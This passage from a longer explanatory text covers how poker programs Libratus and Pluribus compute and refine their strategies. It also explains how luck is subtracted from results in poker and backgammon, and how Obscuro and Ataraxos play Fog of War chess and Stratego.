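Even the simplified game was too large for ordinary CFR, so Libratus used a version that samples. In each simulated hand, one side explores every action it could take, while the other picks actions at random according to its current probabilities. Then the sides swap. The designers made this about three times faster by usually skipping actions with very negative regret. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, explain that skipping also improved the strategy, because all the hands in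 a group share one strategy and those that a good player would already have folded no longer distort it.

### Solving the rest of the hand during play

The blueprint alone was no stronger than earlier programs. Against Baby Tartanian8, the previous best, it lost by 8 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 15. Libratus became much stronger with its second part, which computes a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand during play. The complete program beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 28.

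This calculation normally starts at the third betting round. The obvious method, which Brown and Sandholm call unsafe, is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, work out which hands he is likely to hold, and find the best strategy against them. An opponent who knew this could arrive with different hands. If the calculation ruled out a certain strong hand, for instance, Libratus would have no defense against it.

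When Libratus calculates a new strategy, it lets the imaginary opponent choose, for each hand he might hold, between playing on against that strategy and taking a fixed payment equal to the blueprint's estimate of what the hand is worth. If the opponent could win more than the payment with some hand, he would play on and profit. Solving this extended game with CFR therefore means looking for a strategy that leaves him no better off with any hand. If the estimated payments are wrong by at most Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one available for that part of the game.

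Libratus relaxes this protection for hands that only a bad player would still hold. For example, a good player immediately folds a 2 and a 7 of different suits, the worst starting hand. Libratus can let an opponent who kept that hand earn slightly more late in the game, as long as folding it early remains the better choice. This lets Libratus defend better against more likely hands.

Brown and Sandholm tested the idea on small versions of hold'em, in which they could calculate exploitability exactly. The figures are in mbb per hand:

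| Test game | Blueprint only | With unsafe solving | With safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, two rounds | 91.3 | 5.5 | 22.6 |
| Large, two rounds | 41.3 | 397 | 9.8 |
| Three rounds | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did best in one game but made the strategy almost ten times more exploitable in another. Safe solving reduced exploitability to less than a quarter of the blueprint's in all three games.

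Libratus repeats the calculation whenever the opponent bets an amount that its simplified game leaves out. Earlier programs rounded such a bet to the nearest size in their own simplified games. This does little harm when a $101 bet is rounded to $100, but it can be costly when a $150 bet has to be rounded to $100 or $200. In another small test game, replacing rounding with this "nested" solving reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb. Libratus also changed its own bet sizes from hand to hand, so its opponents kept facing unfamiliar ones.

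### Overnight repairs

On the first two betting rounds, Libratus still usually rounded its opponents' bets, so the professionals could look for sizes that it handled badly. The program's third part fixed these weaknesses during the match. After each day's play, it selected some of the first-round bet sizes based on how often the four players had used them and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint. It computed responses to these overnight and added those that were ready by morning.

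With few exceptions, Libratus used its opponents' bets only to decide which gaps to fill first. The new responses were again approximate equilibrium strategies and would work against anybody. Libratus did not try to exploit its opponents' habits, which would usually have made the program exploitable in turn.

The project used about 25 million core hours, equivalent to one processor core running for more than 2,800 years. About half went into experiments and testing. The blueprint took 6 million core hours, and the other two parts took about 3 million each.

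### How far opponents can adapt

A person who plays thousands of hands against a program can learn a lot about its habits, but as in matching pennies, this knowledge doesn't help against an equilibrium strategy. Anna may learn exactly how often Ben bluffs and calls and will still lose 1/18 of a chip per hand. If his strategy is only close to equilibrium, its exploitability limits what she can gain. Even very strong programs can be vulnerable without this protection. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, point out that programs beat top players of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but people learned to beat them with more experience. They suggest that this may be because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium.

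Libratus does have this protection, but nobody knows how much a perfectly informed opponent could win from the program, because exact exploitability is practical to calculate only in much smaller games. In the small test game, 119 mbb remained exploitable, which is not far below the 147 mbb by which Libratus beat the professionals. But a human opponent would have to discover such weaknesses by playing, with luck obscuring the results, while the program repaired some of the weaknesses every night.

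An equilibrium strategy also misses some possible winnings. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between choosing an action that a perfect player would never choose and choosing reasonable actions at the wrong rates. An equilibrium opponent automatically profits only from the first kind of mistake. Against Ben's equilibrium strategy, Anna loses an extra sixth of a chip each time she opens by betting the 2. But she loses nothing extra by bluffing with every 1, even though Ben could win more from her by adapting his strategy.

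### Pluribus and the limits of looking ahead

When Libratus solved the rest of a hand, it calculated all the way to the end. Every additional player makes this calculation many times larger, so Pluribus has to stop earlier. If more than two players begin the second betting round, for example, its search goes no further than the start of the third. According to *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), limiting the depth probably reduced the time and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

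A chess engine also stops early and estimates the value of the positions it has reached. Rock-paper-scissors shows why this isn't enough for Pluribus. Suppose a program chooses first, without revealing its choice, and looks only one move ahead. If it assumes that its opponent will play the equilibrium strategy, choosing each option a third of the time, then rock, paper and scissors all have an expected value of zero. The program may therefore play rock every time, and a real opponent will soon switch to paper.

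Pluribus deals with this by letting the simulated players change strategy at the point where the search stops. Each player still in the hand can play the rest of it using the blueprint or one of three modified versions, which fold more often, call more often or raise more often. To make the version that folds more, Pluribus multiplies every probability of folding by five and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. A 10 percent chance of folding becomes about 36 percent. If a strategy is too predictable, the simulated opponents can choose the continuation that does best against it, so the search will favor a more balanced strategy.

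Pluribus also keeps track of what its actions reveal. Before any betting, an outside observer would consider all 1,326 possible pairs of private cards equally likely for each player. Pluribus updates these probabilities after each betting round. If its strategy always raises with two aces but raises with a jack and a ten only one time in ten, then a raise makes any particular pair of aces ten times as likely as any particular jack and ten. Pluribus works out a strategy for every hand it could hold, given what the other players have seen, and then follows the part for its actual cards.

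Pluribus makes the same update for its opponents by assuming that they have played as it would have in their place. This is a form of the unsafe solving that Libratus avoided, and Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that it has no guarantee even in two-player games. They used it because it is faster and usually wins more in practice. To reduce the danger, Pluribus always recalculates from the start of the current betting round, which allows for the possibility that opponents have departed from the expected strategy at any point since then.

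Pluribus needed little computing power. It learned its blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server, using 12,400 core hours, about one five-hundredth of what Libratus needed. Brown and Sandholm estimated that renting the computers would cost about $144. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors and averaged 20 seconds per hand against copies of itself, about twice as fast as professionals usually play. Some of the savings came from giving later rounds of training more weight than earlier ones. After 100 rounds, the first round, which is completely random, has 1 percent of the influence in ordinary CFR and about 0.02 percent with the new weights.

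### Equilibrium with more than two players

A player who follows an equilibrium strategy against two or more opponents can still lose on average, even if the rules favor nobody. One reason is that the players may be following different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player independently picks one and takes a place in it, they will probably end up unevenly spaced. This mismatch can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

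One opponent can also affect how much a player loses to another. In a three-player version of Kuhn's game, with a fourth card added, there are equilibria in which the second player can shift chips from one opponent to the other by changing strategy. The second player loses nothing by doing this, and all three players remain in equilibrium. An equilibrium also doesn't protect a player against two opponents who change their strategies together.

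CFR still has some useful properties in games with more than two players. It learns to avoid actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do, and in the long run its average result during training matches that of the best single strategy it could have used throughout. Neither property guarantees that the finished program will beat strong opponents.

The evidence that Pluribus is superhuman is therefore its record against people. It beat elite professionals over 10,000 hands against five of them at a time, and over another 10,000 in which one professional faced five copies of the program. Its results against groups of five were fairly steady over the 12 days of play, which suggests that the players did not find a weakness they could exploit. The rules of poker forbid collusion, and Brown and Sandholm had also asked the players not to collude, so nobody tested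 Pluribus against players working as a team.

Pluribus learned without human examples, so its play is independent evidence about some of the beliefs human players hold. Its strategy supported the belief that merely calling the big blind on the first round is a mistake for everyone except the player in the small blind, who has already paid half of it. But Pluribus often opened the betting on a new round after ending the previous one with a call, which players traditionally consider a mistake.

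### Poker programs before and since

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, with a program called Cepheus. The game has only about 10¹³ decision points, so a faster form of CFR could handle all of it. Other researchers developed DeepStack at the same time as Libratus, and it recalculates its strategy during the hand in a similar way. On the first two betting rounds it searches a limited distance ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand is worth from there. In an online experiment, it beat professionals who did not specialize in the two-player game.

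The yearly competition between poker programs ended in 2018, partly because its strict limits on computing did not suit programs that calculate during play. Its last winner, Slumbot, uses a strategy computed in advance and became the standard opponent for testing new programs. In 2022 it lost by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands to GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that combines neural networks with calculation during the hand. Human players now use GTO Wizard to study the game.

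General-purpose language models have improved quickly at poker. In March 2026 Provost and colleagues, who work for the company behind GTO Wizard, published luck-adjusted results of 5,000 hands between their program, GTO Wizard AI, and each of 14 models. GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb per hand, about twice as much as a player who folded whenever possible. The best model, GPT-5.3, which OpenAI released less than three years after GPT-4, lost 160. In about 2 percent of hands it misread whether its two cards were of the same suit, and it mixed its actions too little. For example, when it raised again after an opponent's opening raise, it nearly always had one of the best hands, so an attentive opponent could fold. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so these losses do not include the extra amount an attentive opponent could have won.

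Two months later, *PokerSkill* (2026) tested a language model that followed a set of written poker rules, without additional training or access to a program that computes equilibria. The paper reports that the model performed within the range of systems that do compute equilibria when playing against a leading benchmark program.

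## How many hands does the better player need to come out ahead?

Libratus needed about 25,000 hands to have a 95 percent chance of leading the four professionals it beat in 2017, even under rules that removed much of the luck. With ordinary dealing it would have needed nearly 80,000. Both figures come from comparing the program's edge with how much results vary from hand to hand. The same comparison shows how often a better player loses a match of any length.

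### Libratus against four specialists

Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou each played 30,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days, usually two hands at a time. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they had good reason to try hard because they shared another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. Betting sites offered odds of 4 to 1 or 5 to 1 against Libratus (Spice 2017, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*).

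To reduce the role of luck, the organizers dealt every hand twice. They paired the professionals, seated the two members of each pair in separate rooms, and gave one the cards that Libratus held against the other. If Libratus had two aces against one professional, the other had two aces against Libratus. Duplicate dealing cancels much of the advantage of getting better cards, but not all of it, because the same cards may lead to a huge pot at one table and an early fold at the other.

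Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Over 120,000 hands, that is 0.147 big blinds per hand, or 14.7 per 100 hands. Spice (2017), in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, gives the rate as 14.7 big blinds per game, which is a hundred times too high. Libratus also beat each of the four professionals individually.

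Brown and Sandholm report a statistical significance of 99.98 percent for the result, or a P value of 0.0002. This means that if the program and the humans had been equally strong, luck would have produced a lead this large in about two of every 10,000 such matches.

### The chance of being ahead

We can use the P value to estimate how much results varied from hand to hand. A result that luck produces twice in 10,000 attempts lies about 3.5 standard errors above zero, or 3.7 if the calculation also counts equally large losses. Dividing the edge of 0.147 big blinds by the midpoint, 3.6, gives a standard error of about 0.04 big blinds. Multiplying that by the square root of 120,000, which is 346, gives a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand, almost a hundred times the edge.

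For a large number of hands *n*, the average result follows a bell curve, and the chance that the better player is ahead is

*P*(ahead) = Φ(edge × √*n* / standard deviation)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its center. After 10,000 hands, *z* is 0.147 × 100 / 14 = 1.05, so Φ(*z*) is 85 percent.

Results in ordinary poker vary more than this. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *AIVAT*, found a standard deviation of about 26 when two programs played a million hands without duplicate dealing, and the margin of error in DeepStack's match against professionals implies about 24. The last column below uses 25.

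| Hands | Chance that Libratus is ahead, match conditions | Chance with ordinary dealing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 72% |
| 120,000 | over 99.9% | 98% |

A professional who played 100 hands against Libratus in an evening would have an almost even chance of leaving with a profit. At the match's pace of 1,500 hands a day, a single opponent would have to play ordinary poker for 52 days before the program had a 95 percent chance of being ahead.

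These figures are based on a true edge of exactly 147 mbb, but 147 is an estimate with a 95 percent margin of error of about 79, so the program's true edge could plausibly have been anywhere from 68 to 226. Under match conditions, the chance of being ahead after 10,000 hands would be 69 percent with an edge of 68 mbb and 95 percent with an edge of 226. The bell curve is also only approximate for short sessions, because a player can win or lose up to 200 big blinds on a single hand.

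The calculation also assumes that every hand is drawn independently from the same distribution. Libratus repaired weaknesses overnight, and the humans studied its play together and adjusted their tactics, so the edge probably changed during the match. Brown and Sandholm consider the assumption reasonable because both sides were adapting, and they give the significance figures mainly to convey the variance.

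### Claudico's disputed defeat

Two years before Libratus, another Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, lost to four professionals, but its developers did not accept that the match had shown it to be weaker. The humans won $732,713 over 80,000 hands, or 92 mbb per hand, a margin that poker professionals consider huge. The university called the match a statistical tie because the lead fell just short of statistical significance (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*). Card Player's *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World’s Top Bot* reported the result as a human victory.

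If the results of single hands varied as much as they did against Libratus, the standard error was about 50 mbb and the humans finished 1.85 standard errors ahead of Claudico. Between equal opponents, luck would give either side a lead that large about 6 percent of the time, and would give it to the humans about 3 percent of the time. Researchers usually require a figure below 5 percent to call a result significant, so the humans' lead is significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only leads in their favor. Brown and Sandholm later used a one-sided test for Pluribus, and by that standard the humans beat Claudico.

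Calling this result a "tie" is misleading. The best estimate of the humans' edge was 92 mbb, and a result just short of statistical significance is poor evidence that two players are equally good.

An organizer free to choose when to stop the match could have changed the verdict. According to *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015), the humans led by $626,892 after 42,100 hands. That is 149 mbb per hand, almost the same rate at which Libratus later won, and it would have passed either test. Over the remaining 37,900 hands the humans won only 28 mbb per hand.

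The players' individual results were even less informative. The Robot Report lists Bjorn Li as $529,033 ahead after his 20,000 hands, Doug Polk as $213,671 ahead, Dong Kim as $70,491 ahead and Jason Les as $80,482 behind. With a standard deviation of 25 big blinds per hand, luck typically moves a 20,000-hand total by about $350,000, so four equally good players could easily have produced this ranking.

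The professionals who played Libratus agreed to play more hands so that the result would be more likely to reach statistical significance. Estimating how much luck each side had and subtracting it also makes the result clearer.

### Subtracting luck in backgammon

Zare (2000), in *Fundamental Equation of Luck and Skill*, writes the result of a backgammon game as a sum:

Final − Initial = Net Luck + Net Skill

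"Final" is the result, and "Initial" is the value of the starting position, which is zero in an even game. Net luck is the total effect of both players' rolls. Net skill is the difference in size between the two players' errors, measured against perfect play. If net luck can be measured, subtracting it from the result leaves net skill.

Zare demonstrates this with a game between two programs, Jellyfish and Snowie, on a scale where a guaranteed win is worth +1 and a guaranteed loss −1. Before one of Jellyfish's rolls late in the game, its position was worth 0.451 averaged over all possible rolls, or a 73 percent chance of winning. Jellyfish rolled a double six, and after it played the roll, its position was worth 0.932, or a 97 percent chance. The luck of that roll was the difference, +0.481.

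The luck of every roll by both players adds up to +0.865 in Jellyfish's favor. Jellyfish won, for a result of +1, so its estimated net skill is 1 − 0.865 = +0.135. This is far closer to the truth than concluding that Jellyfish always wins, but it is probably still wrong. In Snowie's analysis on a stronger setting, Jellyfish's errors were slightly larger than its opponent's. Zare guesses that the adjustment left between a fifth and a tenth of the original noise, and a single game is too short to average out what remains.

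Having Snowie grade every move would avoid this noise, but Snowie would rate its own play as perfect. Subtracting luck avoids this bias as long as the estimates of luck average exactly zero, and Zare explains how to guarantee that. Suppose an engine values a position at 0.2 before the roll, but values the positions after the roll at +1 for half the rolls and −1 for the other half. Measured from 0.2, a good roll counts as +0.8 of luck and a bad one as −1.2, so the average is −0.2. The analyst should instead measure from the average value of the positions after the roll, which is zero, so that a good roll counts as +1 and a bad one as −1. The engine may be wrong about all these positions, but its mistakes then add only noise and favor neither player.

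### Subtracting luck in poker

AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues developed for poker, works in the same way but also has to deal with players who choose their actions at random. Kuhn's three-card game shows how it works. When both players follow the equilibrium strategies worked out earlier, Anna's average result is −1/18 of a chip per hand. Suppose that she draws the 3 and bets, and that Ben holds the 2, calls and loses. Anna has won two chips, and three pieces of luck helped her:

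| Event | Anna's average before | Anna's average after | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna draws the 3 | −1/18 | 7/6 | +22/18 |
| Ben draws the 2, not the 1 | 7/6 | 4/3 | +3/18 |
| Ben calls, which he does a third of the time | 4/3 | 2 | +12/18 |

The luck adds up to 37/18. Subtracting it from 2, or 36/18, leaves −1/18, which is Anna's average result for the game. Every other hand between these two strategies would give the same answer, so in this ideal case a single hand would be enough to measure the edge.

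In a real match between a human and a program, the analyst doesn't know the human's probabilities. The analyst can correct for Ben's call if Ben is the program, because his strategy is on file, but if Ben is the human, that part of the luck stays in the result. AIVAT corrects for the cards and for the program's random choices. It also replaces the program's actual hand with an average over all the hands it could have held, weighted by how likely it was to bet the same way with each.

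As in backgammon, the values used in the corrections can come from any estimate. Burch and colleagues prove that the corrections always average zero, because the probabilities of the cards and of the program's actions are known exactly, so players can't improve their scores by changing their play to suit the method. Better estimates only remove more luck. In a small research game with nearly perfect estimates, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by more than 99 percent. In full no-limit hold'em with crude estimates, the standard deviation fell from about 26 big blinds per hand to about 8.

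Over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, DeepStack won 492 mbb per hand in actual chips, with a 95 percent margin of error of 220. AIVAT gave almost the same average, 486, but with a margin of only 40. To get that precision from the chips alone, DeepStack would have needed about 30 times as many hands.

The adjustment mattered most for individual opponents. Eleven players finished the 3,000 hands the organizers requested. After the AIVAT adjustment, DeepStack was ahead of all eleven, by a statistically significant margin in ten cases. Yet three of the eleven had won chips from the program, so 3,000 hands are not enough to ensure that the better player finishes ahead. Dmitry Lesnoy, for example, finished 87 mbb per hand ahead but was 411 behind after the adjustment.

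### Pluribus after adjustment

Brown and Sandholm used a version of AIVAT to score Pluribus. Thirteen professionals who had each won at least $1 million at poker took turns filling the other five seats. They played 10,000 hands for a share of $50,000. Each kept the same alias throughout, so the players could study one another's habits without knowing who they were. After the AIVAT adjustment, Pluribus won 48 mbb per hand with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm calculated that a program with no edge would have a 2.8 percent chance of doing this well.

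This is much weaker evidence than the Libratus result. The lead was less than two standard errors, and it was sensitive to a few hands. The humans happened to play 13 more hands than the agreed 10,000, and Brown and Sandholm left the extra hands out of the analysis. Pluribus won about 33 big blinds in those 13 hands, compared with 477 in the first 10,000, so including them would have raised its win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb.

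Brown and Sandholm do not state how many chips Pluribus won or lost, but their figures show that the total would have proved little. They estimate that AIVAT reduced the variance by a factor of about nine. The standard error scales with the square root of the variance, so without AIVAT it would have been about three times as large, or 75 mbb. A program with a true edge of 48 mbb would then have about one chance in four of losing chips over 10,000 hands.

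In the second experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The researchers also replayed each hand with another copy in the human's seat, and subtracted that copy's result from the human's. Pluribus won 32 mbb per hand with a standard error of 15. Elias lost 40 and Ferguson 25, but the standard error of the difference between them is about 30, so the experiment can't show which of them played better. The humans' combined result supports the first experiment, and the two experiments together make a good case that Pluribus is the stronger player.

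### Playing until one side has everything

A luck-adjusted score estimates who plays better, but it doesn't change who gets the money. Burch and colleagues also report a series of "freezeouts" between DeepStack and humans, in which the players kept their winnings from hand to hand and continued until one of them had lost all their chips, so each freezeout had one winner.

DeepStack won 14 freezeouts and lost 14. Its true chance of winning each one, estimated with AIVAT, was 59 percent, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. A player with a 59 percent chance of winning each contest has about a 22 percent chance of winning no more than half of 28, so the even score was not very surprising. DeepStack was clearly the better player, but it would still lose about two in every five freezeouts on average.

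For this adjustment, Burch and colleagues valued a position by the player's share of the chips, so a player with three quarters of them counted as having a 75 percent chance of winning. This is a good approximation when the players are evenly matched. It also shows why early luck matters in a freezeout, since a lucky hand at the start changes the odds for the rest of the contest.

### Match length in backgammon

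Backgammon players have a formula for how the length of a match affects the weaker player's chances. The First Internet Backgammon Server, known as FIBS, rates its players with a version of the Elo system that includes the length of the match. If the stronger player is rated *D* points higher and the match is to *N* points, the stronger player wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*√*N*/2000))

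The square root is there for the same reason as in poker. In a match four times as long, the stronger player's expected lead is four times as large, but the typical effect of luck only doubles.

Hans Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player has one chance in three of beating a world-class opponent in a seven-point match. This corresponds to a rating gap of 228 points, since 228 × √7 / 2000 is about 0.30 and 10^0.30 is about 2, which makes the odds two to one. The same gap can be used to calculate the odds for other match lengths. The last column shows a much larger gap for comparison.

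| Match length | Underdog's chance, gap of 228 | Underdog's chance, gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 43% | 24% |
| 7 points | 33% | 4.5% |
| 25 points | 21% | 0.3% |

The fall from 33 to 21 percent agrees with Berliner's view that the underdog would do considerably worse at 25 points. BKG 9.8's win also fits the formula, but the result of a single match would fit almost any formula.

Simple arithmetic provides a better check on the formula. Suppose every game counts one point and the underdog has a 43.5 percent chance of winning each. He then wins a race to seven points 32 percent of the time and a race to 25 points 18 percent of the time, close to the formula's 33 and 21. He should do slightly better in real matches, because doubled games and gammons score several points at once and leave fewer games for skill to have an effect. The formula is still a convention for updating ratings,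 and its predictions for very large gaps or very long matches deserve less trust.

The same luck distorts ratings. Zare considers a program that wins three of every five one-point matches against him, which puts it 350 rating points ahead. It should win 15 matches in a series of 25, but it has a 15 percent chance of winning 12 or fewer, and so losing the series, and a 15 percent chance of winning 18 or more. Someone who rated the program from the series alone might place it 65 points behind him or 825 points ahead. If the players adjusted the results for luck, they could reach the same precision with less than a tenth as many matches.

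### The ceiling on an edge

Zare's equation also implies a limit on how much a player can win on average. Luck averages zero for everybody, so in an even game a player's average result equals his net skill. A perfect player makes no errors, so his net skill equals the total size of his opponent's errors. Greater intelligence can't then improve his dice or reduce his errors any further.

In practice, a very strong player might do slightly better than this against a particular human by steering the game into positions that person handles badly. But any fixed strategy has a best possible reply, and in poker even that reply can win no more than the strategy's exploitability allows. If Anna's only mistake in Kuhn's game is to bluff with every 1, an opponent who can't see her cards can win at most 5/18 of a chip per hand from her on average.

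Nobody has calculated the exploitability of a human professional at no-limit hold'em, so the largest possible edge over one is unknown. Libratus's results showed only that exploitability was probably well above zero for four of the best specialists. In backgammon, if a Performance Rating of zero is close to perfect play, Alexander Strehl's matches between engines imply that a perfect player would beat the best humans by about 0.15 points per game. His own engine should already beat them by about 0.13, so any amount of further intelligence could add only about 0.02 points per game.

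Against weaker opponents there is more to win, and upsets become rarer. The following figures assume that single games have a standard deviation of three points in every case:

| Stronger player's edge per game | Example | Behind after 10 games | Behind after 100 games | Games needed for a 95% chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points | Perfect play against the best humans | 44% | 31% | 1,080 |
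| 0.35 points | World-class humans against BKG 9.8 | 36% | 12% | 200 |
| 1 point | World-class humans against a weak program of the early 1990s | 15% | 0.04% | 25 |

The number of games needed is (1.645 × standard deviation / edge)², so doubling the edge has the same effect as playing four times as many games. A large enough edge can therefore make up for a short contest. But once the stronger player plays perfectly, he can't increase his edge any further, and its size depends on how many mistakes the weaker player makes. A perfect backgammon player would need about 25 games to be reasonably sure of leading an opponent who loses a point per game through mistakes, and more than a thousand to be equally sure of leading one of the best humans.

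## How often does a superhuman program win one game when information is hidden but no dice are rolled?

Against the best human players, superhuman programs have scored 80 percent at Fog of War chess and 85 percent at Stratego, counting a draw as half a win. Against weaker players they scored 95 to 97 percent. Neither game uses dice or cards, so the programs' losses came from ordinary mistakes and from guesses about what a player could not see. In a short version of Stratego, where one wrong guess matters more, a superhuman program scored 55 to 74 percent against three of the world's best players.

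### Guessing in Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares they could move to, a player wins by capturing the enemy king. There is no check or checkmate, so a player can move his king onto an attacked square without knowing it and lose at once. Stalemate, which gives a losing player a draw in ordinary chess, is a loss.

An ending with only the two kings, a draw in ordinary chess, shows how luck can enter a game without dice. In one position Zhang and Sandholm analyze, Black's king stands in a corner and White's king is two squares away along the diagonal. Both players know this, and it is White's turn. White tosses a coin and moves his king to one of two squares, a step closer on one side or the other. Black can't see which, and he can't pass. He has two sensible moves, one of which puts his king next to White's, where White captures it.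 Black therefore loses half the time, however well he plays. If he survives, White still has slightly better chances.

Hidden information also removes some wins that ordinary chess guarantees. When both players can see the board, a king and rook can always beat a lone king. Gehnen and Stannat prove in *Endgames in Fog of War Chess* that this is not true in the fog, although a king and queen or a king and two rooks can still force a win. A forced win has to work even if the player with the lone king guesses right every time, so a player with a rook may still win most of these endings.

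Similar guesses arise from the first moves. In one common opening, Black's natural first move opens a diagonal to his own king. White can then attack the king along that diagonal with the queen, or bring out a knight and threaten a pawn, and Black has no reply that deals with both threats. White does best to usually bring out the knight and rarely attack the king, which gains almost a full pawn on average. If White always made the same choice, Black could prepare for it.

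A player who never randomized would have a much bigger problem. An opponent who had learned his strategy would always know where his pieces were, and would be playing ordinary chess against somebody who could see only part of the board.

### How Obscuro chooses a move

Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, keeps a complete list of the positions that fit its observations so far. The list averages about 17,000 positions, which is too many to analyze, so before each move Obscuro draws a random sample of at most a few hundred and adds whatever still applies from its analysis of the previous move. This produces a small game in which the players don't know which of these positions is the real one.

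Obscuro finds an approximate equilibrium of the small game with a fast version of counterfactual regret minimization, the method that Libratus used. The solution shows which moves each side is likely to make. Obscuro extends its analysis mainly along those lines, solves the larger game, and repeats this until its time runs out. By then it has usually looked about 11 moves ahead, counting both sides. It uses the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the positions where the analysis stops, as if both players could see everything.

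The hardest part is deciding which positions to leave out. In two-player hold'em there are only about 1.6 million combinations of the two players' hands, so a poker program can consider them all. In Fog of War chess the number can exceed 10¹⁸, because it includes positions that matter only through long chains of reasoning about what White thinks Black thinks White knows. Zhang and Sandholm give an example in which nine such steps connect two very different positions, each reached after two moves by both sides. Obscuro cuts these chains short. It ignores a position if Obscuro knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro knows the position isn't the real one. In theory this can lead to mistakes, but Zhang and Sandholm found that it works well in practice.

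Obscuro then chooses at random among at most three moves, but only if its solution looks safe. Otherwise it plays the move with the highest probability. A version that randomized more freely scored only 30 percent against the normal one, so randomizing too much also weakens its play. When a program stops calculating early, some of its probabilities are temporary fluctuations, and following them exactly can mean playing a bad move.

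### Obscuro against people

Zhang and Sandholm first tested Obscuro against players rated from 1450 to 2006 on chess.com, the most popular site for the game. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move. The researchers discarded 17 of the 117 games, mostly because the connection dropped or the opponent left early or lost on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100 and lost three.

They then invited the top-ranked player, rated 2318, to play 20 games over two days, with a night in between to study the first ten. Obscuro won 16–4. If the two had been equally strong, one of them would have won by at least this much only about 1.2 percent of the time (p = 0.0118). Twenty games are enough to show that Obscuro is better but not to measure its advantage precisely. Its true chance of winning a game against this player could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent.

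Engines for ordinary chess are far more reliable. The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* calls them "virtually unbeatable" even for top players. By the Elo formula, an engine rated 3,600 should score about 99 percent against a champion rated 2,850, a gap of 750 points. Obscuro's 80 percent corresponds to a gap of 241 points.

Hidden information may explain only part of this difference. Obscuro is the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, whereas ordinary chess engines have been improving for decades since they overtook humans. Deep Blue scored only 3½–2½, or 58 percent, when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Better Fog of War programs may therefore score well above 80 percent, but guesses like the one between the two kings will keep even a perfect player from winning every game, and nobody knows the highest score possible.

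More thinking time alone would not help Obscuro much. With 16 seconds per move, it scored 52.3 percent over 10,000 games against a copy with eight seconds, a gain of about 16 Elo points. Added to its 241-point lead over the top player, that would raise its expected score from 80 to 81 percent.

### Stratego before Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the one with the lower rank usually leaves the board, and if the ranks are equal, both leave. Bombs and the flag cannot move. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move.

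*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepNash, a program that learned through self-play both to arrange its pieces and to move them. It did not search ahead during a game. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games against people on Gravon, an online platform.

DeepNash was not superhuman, despite its score of 84 percent. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, write that most players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents there were far below the top level. Those opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it.

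### How Ataraxos works

Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which did become superhuman. One neural network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves. Both learned entirely from games the program played against itself. After each batch of games, training raised the probability of moves that had turned out better than expected and lowered the probability of moves that had turned out worse. The program learned only from moves whose results were especially surprising, which made each round of training about two and a half times faster and the program stronger.

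This kind of learning can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Counterfactual regret minimization avoids this by averaging, but Ataraxos limits how much its probabilities can change in one step and pulls them towards random play. The steps and the pull start large and shrink as the program improves. When the researchers weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast for a while but then stopped learning, and its play often became easy to exploit.

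Stratego allows far too many arrangements of the pieces for Ataraxos to list the possible positions as Obscuro does. Instead, a third network, the belief network, goes through the hidden pieces one at a time and estimates the probability that each is of a given type, based on everything Ataraxos has seen and the types already assigned to other pieces. Ataraxos can draw from these probabilities to produce as many plausible boards as it needs.

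Before each move, Ataraxos tries its candidate moves on such boards. It plays about 40 moves ahead, using its move network for both sides, and averages the estimated results. It then shifts its probabilities towards the moves that did best and picks a move at random using the new probabilities. This takes a little over a second.

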